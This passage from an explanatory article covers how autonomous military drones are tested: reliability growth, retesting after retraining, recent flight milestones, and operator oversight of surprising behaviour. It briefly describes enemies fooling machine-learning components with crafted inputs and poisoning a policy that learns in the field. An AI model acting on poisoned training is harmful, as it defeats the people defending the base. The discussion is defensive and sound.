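If *b* is less than 1, failures are becoming rarer. Suppose testers have counted 20 failures after 100 flight hours and 40 after 400. The failures doubled while the hours quadrupled, so *b* = 0.5 and *a* = 2. The current failure rate is the slope of the curve, *abt*^(*b* − 1), which at 400 hours is 0.05 per hour, or one failure every 20 hours. If the trend continues, the play will reach one failure every 100 hours after a total of 10,000 hours of testing, which helps in setting a realistic delivery date.

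But easier tests could produce the same numbers without any improvement in the play, for example if the first 100 hours were gusty and the next 300 were calm. The guidebook warns that most such models don't account for changes in the environment. Retraining a policy can also bring back a fault that engineers thought they had removed, so testers shouldn't assume that one smooth curve describes several versions.

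Testing after fielding is necessary because many serious failures are too rare to appear beforehand. Suppose a fault appears on one night in 3,000. A program of 300 test nights has about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, but once 50 bases use the play every night, the fault will appear about once every two months. The guidebook recommends continuous monitoring, regular exercises and red teams, groups that try to make the system fail.

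This practice exposes users to faults that testers didn't find, and it can disrupt operations and create data that an enemy would like to steal. Monitoring also finds only the failures that appear in the record. If the camera software misses an intruder, the record will look the same as if no one had come, so the base still needs trials with volunteers hiding along the fence.

### When an update means testing again

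The guidebook recommends isolating critical software, such as flight control, from the rest. Testers can then retest changes to the critical software thoroughly and use a shorter process for other changes. This works well for safety but is less helpful for showing that a play still does its job, because code that cannot cause a crash may still affect whether any vehicle watches the northern fence.

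How much testing to repeat after a change depends on how the play adapts. After someone edits a fixed branch, testers need to rerun that branch and the switches into and out of it. A change in how a planner weighs fuel against distance could alter every plan, so testers should rerun the full range of situations, mostly in simulation.

Retraining a learned policy can change any of its decisions. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and each one generally has no simple meaning by itself, so engineers can't tell which behaviors stayed the same by looking at which parameters changed. They should treat the retrained policy as a new play. Search points out that even a policy with ten thousand years of perfect training data would make errors if the latest software update contained a bug.

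A play that learns in the field may change every night. The base could allow each new version to fly only after it passes a fixed set of simulated tests, including rare events such as jamming. If a version fails, the base would restore the last one that passed. The tests would catch the loss of any skill that testers thought to check, but they wouldn't prove that the new version is safe in every situation.

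Testers can also compare versions directly by running the old and new software through the same 3,000 simulated patrols and listing those in which the decisions differ. If there are 40, people can examine each one. Recorded flights are less suitable because, after the first different decision, the aircraft would no longer be where the pictures were recorded.

Testers must sometimes repeat tests even when the software has not changed. The guidebook describes a surveillance aircraft that relies on GPS and was designed for a low-intensity conflict. If commanders send it to a war in which the enemy jams GPS, many of the earlier test results no longer apply. Building a tall hangar next to the fence at the air base could also invalidate earlier results.

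### What flights have shown

Learned policies have flown a full-size fighter since December 2022, when software trained by reinforcement learning controlled the X-62A in a DARPA program. In September 2023, the X-62A flew simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots were aboard the X-62A, but DARPA said they never had to take over during the dogfights.

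By then the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. This was strong evidence that a team could revise learned policies quickly and still fly them safely with a pilot on board, but weak evidence about the reliability of any one version. Even 21 flights of identical software without a failure would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 13 percent.

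Tests of Collaborative Combat Aircraft followed in 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A began flight tests that October, and the company emphasized the aircraft's semiautonomous piloting, according to *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025). In December the US Navy tried mission software on a surrogate, the BQM-177A target drone. According to NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, this was the first time the team had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the remote operator's visual range.

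The tests then became more demanding. Shield AI announced that in February its Hivemind software flew the YFQ-44A and completed every test point needed to show that the two were fully integrated (*Hivemind Successfully Completes First CCA Flight Test Aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A Aircraft*, 2026). By October, an F-22 had directed a YFQ-44A in the air (Singsit, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, 2026). Later that month, Hivemind flew several of the aircraft in formation and carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, 2026).

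General Atomics' YFQ-42A has also fired an air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026). The YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A will join crewed fighters in Emerald Flag, their first large exercise, according to *Τα μη επανδρωμένα μαχητικά YFQ-42A και YFQ-44A της USAF* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026).

That is fast progress for about a year of flying. Each milestone shows that the aircraft can do something, but a behavior that succeeded once could still fail up to 95 percent of the time. To estimate how often a behavior works, testers need to know how many times the team tried it, with which versions, and how often a person took over.

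Search's account is more informative about predictability because it includes a mistake by the software. Search was the first Air Force pilot to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the YFQ-42A. On the first live flight of the shared autonomy software aboard such an aircraft, the software had to hold an altitude and speed and determine which way to turn to stay within an area on the map. The task would have been easy for a person or an ordinary autopilot, but the aircraft made an inappropriate turn. Search then commanded a preplanned heading to reduce the risk of another unexpected turn and a midair collision.

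### Surprises that may be correct

Despite that experience, Search argues that pilots should stop assuming that every surprise is a malfunction, because software that finds its own solutions may do something unexpected but correct. In his example, one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable. A human pilot would adjust the route slightly, but the software may cut across the corner to cover more ground. That route would meet the criteria for the perimeter play if the aircraft stayed inside its limits and still filmed what it had to.

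The argument is reasonable, but its useful surprise is hypothetical, and the surprise that Search describes from a real flight was an error. Operators also have to tell useful surprises from errors quickly. Suppose 90 of 100 surprises are harmless or useful and 10 are dangerous, and operators judge 80 percent of each group correctly. They will stop 8 dangerous actions and 18 harmless or useful ones, so more than two-thirds of their interventions will be unnecessary. They will also let 2 dangerous actions continue.

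Testers can measure this skill by showing operators recordings of good and bad surprises and asking when they would intervene. To estimate the probabilities in the agent manual, Search recommends trying each task in a simulator, but warns that sensor data may differ between training and combat. He also wants the manual to account for the operator's attention. A fighter pilot intercepting an enemy at full speed may be able to send only one command every five minutes, so testers should test the play with five-minute gaps between commands.

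### When no play fits

The operator may also face a situation that the library doesn't cover. Suppose an intruder leaves the base by car, but the only tracking play was written for people on foot. The operator can call that play anyway, combine others, or control an aircraft manually.

Researchers working for the US Army used the term "non-optimal play environments" for situations that a play fits badly. They classified the kinds of bad fit and explored some of them in three experiments. Earlier studies had shown that plays helped in situations for which designers had customized them. The researchers wanted to know whether relying on plays might make operators worse at handling other situations.

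They considered four possible causes. Operators might become complacent and stop monitoring the vehicles. They might expect the usual result and miss signs of a different one. They might lose practice at manual control. Or they might trust the software's choice over their own evidence (automation bias). To measure the combined effect at the air base, testers could have one group of guards use plays for a month while another controls aircraft manually, then give both groups the escaping car scenario.

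Adaptation could reduce this problem or hide it. A tracking play that replans might follow the car for a minute, then lose it on a fast road. A fixed play would probably have failed at once, and the operator would have known to try something else. Testers should therefore include situations that the play is not supposed to handle, and score how quickly it reports that it cannot continue.

### Predictable to the operator or to the enemy

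Some people would restrict adaptation to what engineers can verify, because a commander is responsible for what the vehicles do and needs evidence about the version that will fly tonight. Adaptation can also help an enemy. The guidebook on autonomous systems warns that small, clever changes to the inputs can easily deceive machine-learning components. If a play learns in the field, the enemy can help train it. For example, someone who drives goats along the northern fence every night for a month might teach it to ignore movement there.

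Others reply that a predictable vehicle is easy to exploit. According to the guidebook, trustworthy systems that learn during operations could have significant advantages over static ones that respond predictably to enemy actions. It lists both failing to use such learning and fielding a bad version of it as risks. Search argues that if the Air Force won't let its uncrewed aircraft improvise, it should just buy more remotely controlled drones or missiles.

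A simple model shows how much an enemy can gain from predictability. Suppose the base has one aircraft, and movement at the northern fence may be a real intruder or a decoy for one in the south. An enemy who knows that the aircraft always investigates can send a decoy north and always get through in the south. An enemy who knows that it never investigates can always get through in the north. Now let the aircraft investigate with probability *q*. It catches a northern intruder with probability *q* and a southern one with probability 1 − *q*. The enemy will cross on the side where an intruder is less likely to be caught, so the best choice is *q* = 0.5, which catches half of the intruders even if the enemy knows the rule.

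This play needs no learning, and testers can verify it almost as easily as a fixed one. They check that both responses stay within the limits and that the software chooses between them at the right rate. In 100 simulated alarms, it should investigate between about 40 and 60 times. A play can therefore be unpredictable to an enemy and still stay within its limits, but the operator has to accept not knowing which response will come next.

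Choosing randomly among the programmed branches is not enough when the enemy does something that none of them can handle, such as blinding the cameras with lasers. Replanning or a learned policy may then find a response that no programmer wrote, while a runtime monitor can keep the aircraft within its physical limits. Nobody can guarantee in advance that the new response will work, but it is still better than a branch that is certain to fail.

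The case for learning in the field is weaker, because engineers can often get much of the benefit by updating the policy between missions. They collect examples of the enemy's new tactic, retrain the policy, test it and release a new version. The faster they can do this, the better it works. If the enemy changes tactics every week and approval takes a month, the aircraft will always be about four tactics behind. But if testers can rerun their simulations overnight and fly a few checks the next day, learning during the mission adds much less benefit, and the earlier test results still stop applying as soon as the software changes.
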